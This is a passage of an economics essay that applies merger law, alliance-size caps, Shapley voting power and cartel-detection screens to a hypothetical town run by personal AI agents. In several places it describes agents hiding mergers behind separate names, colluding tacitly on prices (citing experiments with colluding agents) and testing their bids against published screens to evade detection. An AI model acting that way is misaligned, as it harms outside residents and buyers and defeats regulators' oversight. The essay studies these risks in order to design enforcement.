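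Lamoreaux puts more weight on price wars. In *Quantitative and qualitative evidence on the great merger movement*, a chapter of her book, she argues that mergers were most likely in industries where many similar firms had built expensive factories just before the financial panic of 1893. A nail factory might owe $500 a day on its loans and spend $1 on wages and steel for each keg of nails. If it sells 1,000 kegs a day, it needs $1.50 a keg to break even. At $1.20 it loses $300 a day, but it would lose $500 if it closed, so it keeps producing and tries to take its rivals' customers. Its rivals are in the same position. Collusion failed to stop these price wars, and when stock prices recovered at the end of the decade, the manufacturers merged. Her theory also accounts for why makers of wire nails consolidated while makers of steel rails, who went through the same depression, did not.

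These explanations are compatible. Bittlingmayer also thought high fixed costs were important. In Creanza's combined account, price wars gave firms a reason to restrict output, and the courts left merger as the only lawful way to do it. Britain's experience suggests that a merger wave can happen without a ban on cartels, but the ban probably made the American wave larger.

More recent evidence supports this. Many countries have *leniency* programmes, which offer immunity or a reduced penalty to the first cartel member that confesses. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019), in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, studied the programmes that countries adopted between 1990 and 2012. Profit margins fell, as intended, but firms also merged more often, and these mergers hurt the merging firms' business customers. Dong and colleagues suggest that strict merger review might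 have to come before tougher action against cartels.

Marx and Zhou (2018), in *The Dynamics of Mergers among (Ex)Co-Conspirators in the Shadow of Cartel Enforcement*, tracked the members of cartels that the European Commission had caught. Before the Commission introduced leniency in 1996, there was roughly one merger or joint venture a year for every 40 cartels. The rate more than doubled afterwards, then fell in 2008, when the Commission began to offer reduced fines to members who confessed late. But the mergers usually involved only a minority of a cartel's members, so the typical cartel did not become a single firm.

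Agents have no factories to combine, so merging might be very easy for them. In that case they would merge even if cartels were legal, and a ban on agreements would make less difference than it did in the 1890s. The main drawback would probably be for their principals, who would each lose an agent that works for them alone. If a ban pushed anyone into merging, it would be the people who value having such an agent.

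Most of the 1890s consolidations did little lasting damage to competition. Lamoreaux found that high prices attracted new firms and that the consolidations quickly lost market share unless something kept newcomers out. But a merged agent that controlled 501 of the town's votes would face no newcomers.

### What would count as a merger of agents?

Marx and Zhou counted a deal as a merger only if it transferred control, for example by leaving one company with more than half of another's shares. Nobody owns shares in an agent, so a law on agents would need a different definition. It should probably cover at least four arrangements.

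The simplest kind of merger is a *shared successor*. Two neighbours retire their agents, and a new agent acts for both. Outsiders would see that one agent now answers for both households. To hide this, the successor could keep using both old names, and the neighbours could describe the arrangement as two subscriptions to the same service. Because millions of people really do have separate subscriptions to one service, the legal test would have to be whether the service ever sacrifices one subscriber's interests for another's.

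Agents could also remain separate programs but adopt *one combined objective*, such as the weighted sum U. With equal weights, each agent would then turn down a deal that gained its own principal $50 and cost another member $80. An outsider could test for this by offering such deals, but a cartel member who feared retaliation might refuse them too. An ordinary contract can also have the same effect as a combined objective. If the growers agree to pool their profits and divide them equally, each grower receives

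(π₁ + π₂ + … + π₃₀) / 30

where π₁ is the first grower's profit, π₂ the second's and so on. An agent that maximises this amount makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises the total. Every agent still works only for its own principal, yet together they price like a single seller.

Under an *irrevocable delegation*, an agent permanently hands certain decisions, such as how to vote on water, to another agent. A public register of proxies would show who votes for whom, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a principal can take her vote back. For example, the contract might allow her to leave at any time but set an exit fee greater than everything she owns.

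Standard Oil hid a merger in a similar way. Ohio law barred corporations from owning shares in other companies, so shareholders of the companies Standard controlled transferred their shares to a board of trustees, who voted on their behalf. The trustees had much the same power as the owners of a single company. After Ohio's highest court ordered Standard Oil to leave the trust in 1892, it became a New Jersey holding company and kept its monopoly (Lamoreaux 2019, *The Problem of Bigness*).

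Finally, agents may be under the *common control* of a third agent that can overrule them. Outsiders might notice that the agents all change course at the same moment, or that each contacts the same address before it replies. The agents could call the controller an adviser and its orders recommendations. They could also show that they often reject its advice, but that would prove little if they did so only on matters the controller didn't care about. In *Copperweld*, the Supreme Court treated a subsidiary as part of its parent even if the parent rarely interferes, because the parent can take full control at any moment.

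The jury in that case had considered whether the two companies had separate offices, officers, records and bank accounts. Signs like these would be nearly useless for agents, which could create separate names and accounts in seconds. It may be better to treat two agents as merged on a particular question if their principals can no longer make them act separately on it without losses they couldn't realistically bear. Under this definition, a water pledge that nobody can withdraw until autumn is a merger for the summer. A profit pool that any grower can leave tomorrow is still a contract.

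If the law is stricter on agreements than on mergers, or the reverse, any definition separating the two will invite evasion. The US Clayton Act of 1914 prohibited mergers that might substantially lessen competition, but *Do We Want a New, Tough Antimerger Law?* (1980) describes a "cavernous loophole" in it. The Act covered purchases of a competitor's shares, so companies bought the competitor's factories instead. Congress didn't close the loophole until 1950. A law on agents could reduce this problem by judging every arrangement by the same test of harm to outsiders, whether its members call it a contract or a merger.

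### Which steps of merger review would survive?

Merger review usually starts with *notification*. In the US, companies generally have to notify the government before completing deals worth more than about $130 million. Agents could file within a second. They could attach their full instructions and the weights they had agreed for each principal, which would give an enforcer far more information than most companies' documents do, though agents that wanted to hide a merger would not file.

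Companies must then observe a *waiting period*. In the US this is usually 30 days, or longer if the authorities ask for more information. The European Commission has 25 working days for an initial review and typically another 90 for an in-depth investigation. Companies mostly comply because a merger needs lawyers, lenders and share transfers, which make it hard to complete in secret. Agents that can merge in ten seconds could finish before the enforcer had begun its review. An enforcer with its own AI systems might need only minutes for the analysis, but the people affected would still need time to object.

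During the wait, the authority decides whether the merger would *substantially lessen competition*. Suppose two growers with neighbouring stalls each sell 100 kilos of tomatoes a day at $3 a kilo, with costs of $2 a kilo. If one raises her price to $3.20, she sells 80 kilos and her profit falls from $100 to $96, so she leaves the price alone. But her neighbour picks up half of the 20 kilos she loses and earns another $10. If the two merge, the same price rise increases their joint profit by $6, and shoppers pay more although nobody has colluded. An enforcer can estimate this from sales records, and the calculation works just as well for agents.

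The test is much less useful for the water bloc, because its 501 members don't sell anything. But outsiders can try to win some of them over, so the members compete in another sense, and a merger ends that competition. A suitable test for voting agents might therefore be whether the merger would leave outsiders with nobody left to persuade.

The last step is a *remedy*. An authority may seek to block the merger, require the companies to sell part of the business, or accept promises about their future behaviour. It can also seek a break-up years later, but by then the merger may already have caused harm. Standard Oil had about 90% of the US petroleum industry by the end of the 1870s, and the Supreme Court didn't break it up until 1911. The holding company still consisted of separate companies with their own refineries, so it could be split into those companies.

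A merged agent may have no such parts. But unlike a company, an agent can be copied, so the town could require every agent to save a working copy of itself before merging. The copy would lack anything its principal had told the merged agent since then, but she could bring it up to date. Restoring it would not undo what the merged agent had done. If the merged agent had used its 501 votes to reserve the reservoir for its members, that rule would remain in force after the break-up.

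### Prior approval or a default ban

Under both US and EU rules, companies may normally go ahead if the authority does nothing before its deadline. Under *prior approval*, a merger could not go ahead until the authority approved it. The town could refuse to recognise votes or contracts from a merged agent until the enforcer had approved it, so agents would gain little by merging quickly. This would work best against shared successors, which need permission to act for several people. It would work less well against agents that had secretly adopted a combined objective, because each could keep voting and signing contracts under its own name.

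The enforcer would also have to watch for large mergers built up in small steps. If agents merge in pairs, and the merged agents then merge in pairs, nine rounds produce an agent that represents 512 people. At ten seconds a round, this takes a minute and a half. The first few mergers would look harmless, so each application would have to list everyone the merging agents already represent. The American steel industry also consolidated in stages, but over several years. Fourteen mills formed a wire company in 1898. Its successor owned nearly every wire nail plant in the country by 1900, and U.S. Steel absorbed that successor in 1901.

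A *default ban* would go further and prohibit agents with different principals from merging, apart from listed exceptions. These might cover the agents of household members or of neighbours who share a garden, and the permission could lapse each year unless every principal renewed it. The enforcer would have far fewer applications to judge and fewer chances to make an irreversible mistake.

The ban would also prevent some useful mergers. Creanza found that firms that held patents before joining the 1890s consolidations roughly quadrupled their patenting afterwards, and that the merger wave increased breakthrough inventions by 13% between 1905 and 1940. Much of the gain came from corporate research laboratories, which small firms could rarely afford. Personal agents could probably pay for a laboratory by pooling money under a contract, so they would have less need to merge. A default ban would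 therefore be easier to accept if the law still allowed useful coalitions such as the roof buyers'.

Lawmakers could write the ban as a right for principals. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a corrigible AI is one whose successors a human can shut down too. If every personal agent had to meet this standard, a resident who joined the water bloc could still stop the merged agent from acting for her. Her right would have to be limited to her own share, because otherwise any member could shut down the agent for the other 500. The bloc would then again be a coalition that its members could leave. The law would also have to stop her from signing the right away, or the bloc would make that a condition of joining.

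## How would a cap on alliance size be set and counted?

A size cap would stop an alliance of 501 agents from winning every vote, while a right to leave would do so only if some of their principals wanted to leave. The enforcer also wouldn't have to decide whether the agents had signed a contract or merged. But someone would have to choose what to limit and how strictly, and then work out which agents belong to the same alliance.

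### What should the cap limit?

Members are the easiest thing to count, but a cap on members would miss an alliance of forty landowners who hold most of a town's farmland. A cap on wealth would limit them only if the enforcer could find out what they own, which is difficult when people hold land through companies and relatives.

Computing power might matter more among agents than among people, because an agent with more of it can examine more offers and plan further ahead. But anyone can rent it by the hour, so a coalition could pass an inspection on Monday and have ten times as much the night before a vote. If the agents rent from data centres all over the world, there is also no obvious total from which to calculate 20% of the town's computing power.

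Votes suit a cap much better. The town has exactly 1,000 of them, and nobody can rent more.

A percentage cap works worst for private force. In a town with no guards, the first resident to hire one controls 100% of the private force. If five landowners hire two guards each, they each meet a 20% cap, but their neighbours are no safer. A limit on force would probably have to be a fixed number of guards or drones, or a fraction of what the town's police have.

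The town could set several caps at once and require every coalition to stay under all of them, but each added cap would catch more harmless groups. A cap on the share of commercial ovens a group owns, for example, would catch two sisters who run the only bakery in town. It seems best to cap only what lets a coalition impose its decisions on people who want nothing to do with it, mostly votes, force and essentials such as the reservoir.

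### The Herfindahl index

Competition authorities rarely set a fixed maximum size. They usually assess how concentrated a market is and how much a merger would add to that concentration. Their standard measure is the Herfindahl index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight. Five equal firms give 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a single firm gives 100² = 10,000.

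Suppose five roofers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 20% and 5% of the work. The index is

30² + 25² + 20² + 20² + 5² = 2,350.

If the smallest roofer merges with one of the 20% firms, the shares become 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and the index rises by 200 to 2,550. The rise depends only on the shares of the two merging firms. If those shares are a and b, the merger replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², which is larger by 2ab, or 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 in this case.

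US authorities would presume that this merger is illegal. Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 Merger Guidelines, the presumption applies if a merger raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The firms can rebut the presumption with evidence that the merger would do no harm.

The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in February 2025, after a change of government, that these guidelines remained in effect. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says they still shape merger review. The authorities used thresholds of 1,800 and 100 from 1982, raised them to 2,500 and 200 in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, and lowered them again in 2023. Under the 2010 thresholds, the roofers' merger would have narrowly avoided the presumption,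 because it adds exactly 200 points and the presumption required more.

The authorities cited "experience and evidence" for the return to 1,800 but did not set it out. The 30% figure comes from a 1963 case in which the Supreme Court blocked a bank merger. The Court declined to name the smallest dangerous share but was sure that 30% was large enough. That merger would have raised the index by roughly 600 points, so the case gives little support for a presumption that starts at an increase of 100.

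The same thresholds would work badly for the town's votes. If all 1,000 agents are separate, each has 0.1% of the votes and the index is 10. A single bloc could grow to 423 agents before the index passed 1,800. The 30% test covers smaller blocs, but it applies only if the index also rises by more than 100 points, and a bloc of 300 that admits one more resident adds only 2 × 30 × 0.1 = 6. A bloc could therefore grow to a majority one resident at a time without triggering the presumption. US authorities can examine a series of acquisitions as a whole, and the town would have to do the same, for instance by comparing each bloc with its size a year earlier.

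The index can also rank towns in the wrong order. A town with one bloc of 51% and no other alliances scores about 2,600, while a town with three equal blocs scores about 3,330, even though none of its blocs can win a vote alone.

### Power grows faster than size

A better measure for votes is how often a bloc decides the result. Suppose the agents sign a proposal one after another, in random order, and it passes with the 501st signature. The voter who takes the total to 501 is *pivotal*. A voter's *Shapley value* is its probability of being pivotal. If all the agents vote separately, each has a Shapley value of 1 in 1,000.

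Suppose 200 agents form a bloc that signs as a unit. It may sign before all of the other 800, after all of them, or anywhere in between, which makes 801 equally likely positions. The bloc is pivotal if between 301 and 500 others sign before it. If fewer have signed, the bloc brings the total to 500 at most, which is not enough to pass the proposal, and if more have signed, the proposal has already passed. The bloc is therefore pivotal in 200 of the 801 positions, which gives it 25% of the power with 20% of the votes.

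The general formula follows in the same way. Let the bloc have a share w of the votes, less than half, and let everyone else be a tiny separate voter. When the bloc's turn comes, a fraction x of the others have signed, so the proposal has x(1 − w) of all votes. The bloc is pivotal if this is less than a half without the bloc and at least a half with it:

x(1 − w) < ½ and x(1 − w) + w ≥ ½.

Solving both conditions for x gives

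(½ − w)/(1 − w) ≤ x < ½/(1 − w).

Every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the probability that the bloc is pivotal is the length of this interval:

½/(1 − w) − (½ − w)/(1 − w) = w/(1 − w).

A bloc with a third of the votes therefore has 50% of the power, one with 45% of the votes has 82%, and one with half the votes has 100%.

The formula divides the bloc's votes by everyone else's, so the result depends on turnout. If the bloc's 200 agents always vote but only 320 of the other residents do, the bloc's power is 200 ÷ 320, or 63%. A cap that compared blocs with the electoral roll would not account for turnout.

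John Milnor and Shapley worked out the theory for a few large voters among countless small ones in *Values of Large Games II* (1978). They called the small voters an "ocean" because they assumed these voters had no organisation. One of their results seems to suggest that small voters have no reason to organise. Suppose 200 newcomers move to a town of 800. If they vote as a bloc, they have 25% of the power, or 0.125% each, which is the same share each of the 800 had before they came.

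Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras (2019), in *Oceanic Games*, applied the theory to the companies and individuals who run blockchains, and they consider this reading misleading. The newcomers should compare arriving as a bloc with arriving separately, which would give each only 0.1% of the power. Leonardos and colleagues also simulated a single bloc forming among small players. Its members had more power per unit of resources than outsiders from the start, and the gap widened as the bloc grew. In the town, each member of a 200-agent bloc has 0.125% of the power and each outsider has 0.094%, so outsiders have a reason to join that gets stronger with every recruit.

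A second large bloc can change this. With two blocs of 40% each, Leonardos and colleagues calculate that the remaining 20% of voters have half the power, because either bloc can win with their help. But the calculation treats every order of signing as equally likely. If the two blocs prefer to ally with each other, they have 80% of the votes between them and don't need anyone else's.

Real voters don't sign in random order, since people tend to side with those who want similar things. The Shapley value is therefore useful for comparing caps, but it can't predict who will win a particular vote. It does suggest that a small bloc's power stays close to its size. By the formula, a bloc with 5% of the votes has 5.3% of the power. Similarly, *Large Games* (Wooders and Zame, 1987) proves that in a broad class of games with many players, a small group that acts together has almost the same value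 as its members have separately.

### What happened to earlier caps

Since 1994, US law has barred regulators from approving an interstate merger that would give a bank more than 10% of the country's deposits (ILSR, *Market Share Cap*). Brookings' *It's Time to Let Banks, Even Big Ones, Compete* (2006) criticized Congress for choosing this limit, and a 30% limit within each state, arbitrarily. With the Shapley formula, the town could at least base its cap on a limit to each bloc's power, though it would still have to decide how much power is too much. To keep any bloc's power below 10%, for example, it would cap each bloc at about 9% of the votes.

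The deposit cap applies only to acquisitions, so a bank may pass 10% by attracting customers. By 2014, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had all passed 10%, partly because they had taken over failing rivals during the financial crisis, according to Fortune (2023). The cap largely stopped the three from buying other banks for the next decade. But it exempts purchases of failing banks, so JPMorgan could buy First Republic in 2023 despite already holding more than 10% of deposits (*Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks*, 2023). The cap also doesn't cover purchases of institutions such as savings and loans, according to ILSR's *Market Share Caps*.

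Congress also capped a company's share of all financial companies' liabilities at 10%. According to Civic Source's *Section 1852*, this cap too covers only acquisitions, and the Federal Reserve can exempt the purchase of a failing bank. The House of Representatives' *Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act*, a bill from December 2025, would allow such exemptions only to prevent serious economic or financial harm. State limits have mostly weakened. More than 15 states have abolished theirs, often at the request of bank lobbyists, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which criticises the loopholes.

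Letting a bank grow by winning customers makes sense, because a bank that had to turn them away would have no reason to offer better terms. This argument is much weaker for a voting bloc, which is as dangerous to outsiders if it attracts 501 willing members as if it absorbs other blocs. Emergencies would be harder to handle. If a provider collapsed and left 150 residents without agents, the largest coalition might be the only one able to take them in that day.

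The effect of a cap depends on the counting rule, as US limits on television ownership show. In 2004, Congress barred any company from owning stations that reach more than 39% of US households with televisions. The previous limit was 35%, and the new one let Viacom and News Corporation keep stations they would otherwise have had to sell. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) counts a UHF station as reaching only half the households in its area, because UHF signals used to be weaker. The switch to digital television in 2009 removed that disadvantage, but the FCC still applies the discount, so a company that owns only UHF stations can reach 78% of households under the 39% cap.

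Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna took it well over the limit even with the discount, but the FCC approved the deal. McDermott's *US M&A activity* (2026) reports that eight states sued to block it and that DirecTV obtained a court order pausing the companies' integration.

Commodity regulators have had to deal with people who divide their holdings. The US limits how many futures contracts a speculator may hold, mainly to prevent anyone from cornering the supply of a crop. In 1977, the limit for soybeans was 3 million bushels. Members of the Hunt family of Texas each stayed within it, but together they held more than 20 million bushels. A federal appeals court agreed with the regulator that they had traded together, so their holdings counted as one.

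Some blockchains have a similar problem with *staking pools*, in which people combine their coins to earn rewards for helping to maintain the shared record. Cardano stops increasing a pool's rewards once it reaches a certain size, but the same operator can open a second pool. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) models a system in which a pool earns a fixed reward if it holds a minimum stake, and nothing extra for holding more. If the minimum is 32 coins, somebody with 100 would do best to run three pools under different names and put the remaining four coins into someone else's.

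Kiayias and colleagues found that how a pool divides its reward affects the incentive to use several names. Under the usual rule, which rewards members in proportion to their coins, some can gain by spreading their coins across pools. If members instead receive their Shapley values, nobody gains by splitting in the outcomes the study identified, and the number of pools is still at least three-quarters of the maximum. Rewarding members in proportion to the square root of their coins made the problem worse.

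The square-root result matters for a town that would rather shrink the influence of large coalitions than ban them, because a coalition could gain votes by splitting. If a coalition's votes equal the square root of its membership, a coalition of 100 gets 10 votes. If it splits into four groups of 25, each gets 5 votes, for a total of 20.

Voluntary limits seem even less promising. In 2022, Lido, a service that pools coins on the Ethereum blockchain, had about a third of all staked coins, and the people who govern it voted overwhelmingly against capping that share.

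### Who counts as one alliance?

A cap has to count agents that are bound to vote together or that answer to the same decision-maker. It can't count everybody who votes the same way, because every measure needs at least 501 votes to pass in the town.

Counting becomes complicated when coalitions overlap, as when an agent belongs to both the roof buyers and a water bloc. The enforcer would do better to count separately for each question. A resident who is bound to the roof buyers on roofs and to the bloc on water would add one member to each. If the enforcer instead treated groups that share a member as one alliance, a chain of shared members would soon connect the whole town, because most residents would probably belong to several groups.

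*Nested* coalitions can hide a small group's control over a large one. Suppose three coalitions of 200 agents each obey a 20% cap, and each casts all its votes the way a majority of its members choose. They then form a federation in which all three vote the way any two of them decide. A decision needs only 101 members in each of two coalitions, so 202 residents can direct 600 votes and win any election in town. The enforcer would have to count the federation as a single alliance of 600, even if its coalitions call themselves separate.

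*False identities* can make a bloc's share of the population look smaller than it is. A bloc of 300 could register as two blocs of 150 and seem to obey the cap. Or it could register 500 imaginary residents who belong to no bloc, so that its 300 members appear to be 20% of a population of 1,500. Counting people instead of agents would prevent this if the town can check that every principal exists and has registered only once. That check is reasonable in a town of 1,000, where people know their neighbours, but much harder on a network where anyone can open an account.

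*Secret common control* is harder to rule out, because everyone involved may be real. For example, two blocs of 200 might claim to be independent. Each would have 22% of the power by the formula that Leonardos and colleagues use for two blocs. If one controller directs both, they are a single bloc of 400 with 67% of the power.

Securities law has dealt with hidden alliances for decades. In the US, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a public company's voting shares must disclose the stake. Investors who agree to act together in buying, holding or selling the shares count as one person, so three funds with 2% each must disclose their holdings if they have such an agreement, even an unwritten one. Investors who only exchange opinions about the company don't count as a group.

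Britain's takeover rules impose a heavier consequence, since anyone who reaches 30% of a company's votes must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares. The rules add together the votes of people *acting in concert*, which means cooperating to gain control under a formal or informal understanding. They presume that some people, such as close relatives or a company and its directors, are acting in concert unless they show otherwise.

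The town could borrow both ideas. It could require coalitions to register once they reached 50 members, long before they neared a 20% cap. The enforcer could also presume that agents are allied if they have given the same third party power to overrule them. But the investors' rules depend on an understanding between people, and similar agents might act together without one.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, propose a way around this problem. They studied the auction in which specialist firms bid to add the next block of transactions to the Ethereum blockchain. A firm may lawfully bid under several names, and one used six. On the day they examined, there were 40 bidding identities, and the Herfindahl index, calculated from how often each identity had the leading bid, was 655. When they used public labels to group the identities by operator, they found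 23 operators, and the index rose to 2,277. When they also grouped some of these operators by similar bidding behaviour, 20 remained, and the index rose to 2,782.

The same auction therefore looks either open or highly concentrated by US standards, depending on who counts as a bidder. The bids showed the same patterns whether they came from one operator using several names or from several conspirators, and Xu and colleagues know of no statistical test that separates the two cases. They argue that regulators should stop trying to tell them apart and instead count how many independent decision-makers a market has.

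This suits a size cap well, because the cap is meant to limit a single decision-maker's power, whether or not that decision-maker arose through a conspiracy. But the count was far from exact. The labels covered only firms that had won at least one block, and the figures came from a single day. Grouping identities by behaviour alone was unreliable. At one setting, it split an operator's five identities and combined two operators that the labels kept apart. An enforcer in the town that wrongly combined two coalitions in this way would punish them for an alliance they had never formed.

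It is also unclear whether agents from the same provider are independent decision-makers. If each resident counts separately, the town's index is 10. If each provider counts as one decision-maker, and residents choose providers in the proportions Sensor Tower reported for AI assistants, the index is above 3,000. The choice between these counts should probably depend on who decides how the agents vote. A resident who tells her agent how to vote is making her own decision, whichever company built the agent. If she and 463 others with the same provider let their agents choose how to vote, the provider may be making the decision.

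### Too low or too high

Even if alliance size could be counted perfectly, the cap would still have to be chosen. For each cap, the table gives the power of one bloc of that size if everyone else is separate, and how many such blocs would make a majority in the town.

| Cap on votes | Largest bloc | Its power | Blocs needed for 501 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 agents | 5% | 11 |
| 10% | 100 agents | 11% | 6 |
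| 20% | 200 agents | 25% | 3 |
| 30% | 300 agents | 43% | 2 |
| 40% | 400 agents | 67% | 2 |

Under a 30% cap, two blocs can divide the reservoir between their members. If they sign an agreement to do this, the enforcer can count them as one alliance of 600 and break it up. But they might not need an agreement, because each could support the other's proposals for as long as the other did the same, as two sellers can keep prices high by watching each other.

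A low cap makes such an understanding harder because more blocs have to take part. Groups of five agents barely colluded in the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight, so eleven blocs might still collude.

A low cap also prevents more useful cooperation than a high one. If a 5% limit applied to purchases as well as votes, the eighty roof buyers would have to divide into two groups, and each would get a smaller discount. The residents downstream of a polluting factory would need twenty separate coalitions. If the factory needed the consent of all twenty, each could hold out for more money, and a deal that would have benefited everyone might fail.

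The town could avoid some of these problems by setting a low cap for binding votes and a higher one for purchases. It would also need an exception for coalitions that any affected resident may join on equal terms, so that everyone downstream could bargain together. The exception would have to exclude sellers such as the growers, because open membership would strengthen their cartel.

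## Could collusion between agents be detected?

A cap on alliances or a ban on cartels works only if somebody notices when agents break it. Competition authorities have looked for secret cartels for more than a century and still don't know what share they catch. Agents could leave much fuller records than human conspirators, but they could also coordinate without any one agent behaving suspiciously.

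### How many cartels do authorities catch?

The best-known estimate of the chance of catching a cartel comes from *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991). It used the duration of conspiracies that US authorities had caught to calculate that they had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a given price-fixing conspiracy in any one year. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) used the same method and got 10.7% for Spain. It also cites a similar estimate of about 13% for the EU, and another that adapts a method from ecology to use how often the authorities catch convicted firms again. That method gives 10% to 20% for the EU in most years from 1985 to 2009.

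The fine needed to deter a cartel depends on the chance of detection. In the simple model that García-Verdugo and colleagues describe, a fine deters a cartel if it is at least the yearly illegal profit divided by the yearly chance of being caught. The thirty growers' cartel makes an extra $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. If the chance of being caught is 15%, the fine has to be about $7.3 million, or $243,000 for each grower. If the chance is 1%, each grower would have to pay about $3.7 million, probably more than her farm is worth.

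The real chance of detection could well be that low. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, point out that how long cartels last shows only how quickly they end, and many end because their members fall out. Suppose 15% of cartels end each year. If the authorities catch 14% a year, they eventually catch about 93% of all cartels. If they catch 1% a year and the other 14% collapse on their own, they eventually catch about 7%. The cartels they catch would have lasted equally long on average in both cases. In 2014, a group of economists told a US appeals court that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, citing Bryant and Eckard. Harrington and Wei show that Bryant and Eckard's estimate can't support any figure for the share that goes undetected.

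Finland provides evidence on how common cartels are when nobody has to hide them. Cartels were legal there until the early 1990s, and from 1958 the government kept a register of them. In *Cartels Uncovered*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018) found from the files that 134 of 193 manufacturing industries had at least one nationwide cartel at some time between 1951 and 1990. The files don't show whether the other 59 had one. The researchers used a statistical model to fill these gaps and estimated that nearly every industry had a cartel by the end of the 1980s, because cartels kept forming and rarely ended.

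This doesn't mean nearly every industry has a secret cartel today. Hyytinen and colleagues note that some Finnish firms may have believed a court would enforce their agreements, and that writing down and registering an agreement probably made it more stable. But firms evidently find cartels worth having when the law permits them, and agents could form them with far less effort. If the town's enforcer had found no cartels after a year, it would be rash to conclude there were none.

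A yearly chance of detection is also a poor guide to the risk that short-lived alliances face. If detection is equally likely on every day, a 15% yearly chance is about 0.04% a day. The growers have to keep their cartel going all summer to profit from it, but the water bloc could form in the morning, win its vote in the afternoon and dissolve by evening. Everyone would see the result of the vote, but by the time the enforcer investigated, the alliance would no longer exist.

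### Signs of collusion in bids

Authorities used to wait for a complaint or a confession. Some now also use *screens*, statistical tests that look for signs of collusion in prices, bids or other behaviour.

Suppose five roofers bid to repair the town hall, and the town has secretly decided to pay no more than $48,000. The two lowest bids are $50,000 and $50,100. Both are too high, so the town asks all five roofers to bid again. If the roofers are competing, the two lowest bidders each have about an even chance of being lower this time, because their first bids were so close. If the roofers have agreed who gets the job, the same one will almost certainly be lowest again.

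Collusion can be proven from bidding patterns across thousands of auctions, but not from a single auction. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes Japanese auctions from 2003 to 2005 in which the lowest bidder stayed lowest in more than 95% of rebids, even when the two lowest initial bids had been nearly tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time, as they would if both were bidding only to make the auction look competitive.

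Many other suspicious patterns have innocent explanations. If three roofers win jobs in turn, they may be sharing out the work, or each may be too busy after a win to bid low for the next job. If the same roofer always repairs the school, the others may be choosing not to compete with her, or she may already know the roof.

Chassang and Kawai describe a test for collusion that compares bidders who barely won with bidders who barely lost. If the bidders are competing, a near-tie could have gone either way, so the two groups should look alike. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, agreed that whichever of them already supplied a school district would keep it. Roughly 80% of the bidders who barely won there had held the contract before, compared with about 20% of those who barely lost. Elsewhere in Ohio, existing suppliers also won more often overall, but they had no clear advantage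 in near-ties.

*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) looks for bidding that makes no sense for a firm that is truly competing, whatever its information or costs. In about 85,000 Japanese auctions, surprisingly few losing bids were just above the winning one.

To see why this is odd, suppose a roofer bids $10,000 on each of 100 jobs and wins 20, and nobody else bid less than $10,300 on those 20. She could have bid just under $10,300 each time, won the same jobs and earned almost $6,000 more. A roofer who was really competing might miss this a few times, because she can't see the other bids in advance, but over hundreds of auctions she ought to notice and raise her bids. A cartel might leave the gap on purpose, so that its chosen winner can't lose by accident.

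The screen works without data on what a roof costs. If a bidder could raise her bids by 5% and lose only 1% of her jobs, she would take in more money and have fewer roofs to build, so the higher bids would increase her profit whatever a roof costs. Chassang and colleagues also found that cutting bids by 2% of the maximum price would have more than quadrupled bidders' chances of winning, which should attract any competitor whose profit margin isn't very thin.

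A firm can fail this test without colluding, for example if winning one contract changes its costs on the next. But other evidence suggests that the test detects cartels. Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms whose bids were in the data, and in three of the groups the gap disappeared once the investigation began. The firms in the fourth group, which supplied prestressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seem to have gone on colluding for some time.

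Firms can also learn to pass a screen. Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked firms' bids after an intervention and found that the bids began to pass a test for bid-rigging. The firms were apparently still colluding but hiding the evidence. Agents would probably learn this faster, since an agent could run every published screen on its planned bids before submitting them.

Even a convincing screen seldom gives a court enough to act on, because it doesn't show that anyone made an agreement. Chassang and Kawai suggest that a buyer who suspects a cartel can change the auction instead. In Japanese cities, a guaranteed minimum price led to lower winning bids where a cartel was likely, apparently because members could no longer threaten cheaters with a ruinous price war. In national auctions, prices fell after the transport ministry began scoring proposals on quality as well as price. The scores were subjective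 enough that a cartel couldn't be sure its chosen firm would win. The town could try either change on the roofers without proving anything against them.

### Auditing one seller's agent

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that measures a seller's *calibrated regret* from her records alone. For each price she charged, the auditor works out how much more she would have earned by charging some other price on those occasions, if everyone else's prices had stayed the same.

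Suppose a grower's tomatoes cost her $2 a kilo. At $3 she sells 30 kilos a day and makes a $30 profit. At $2.90 she would have sold 60 kilos and made $54, so her regret, the profit she missed, is $24 a day. An agent that kept records and competed for customers would soon have found the lower price. If her regret stays high for months, something other than competition is probably keeping her price up.

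The calculation leaves out how the other growers would have responded to a price cut. Even if the grower kept her price at $3 only because a cut would have started a price war, she fails the audit, so it can catch tacit collusion. Donald Turner thought that courts couldn't sensibly forbid people to collude in this way. But programmers already know how to write pricing algorithms that pass this audit, and Hartline and colleagues argue that a regulator could reasonably require every seller to use such an algorithm.

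The auditor also has to know what the grower would have sold at $2.90. In the original version, her agent had to charge every possible price occasionally so that the auditor could find out. An honest seller might have good reasons to avoid some prices, or might just prefer $2.99 to $3. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped the requirement. If an agent has never tried a price, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, and the agent passes if even that regret is low. Honest agents can therefore pass without trying every price.

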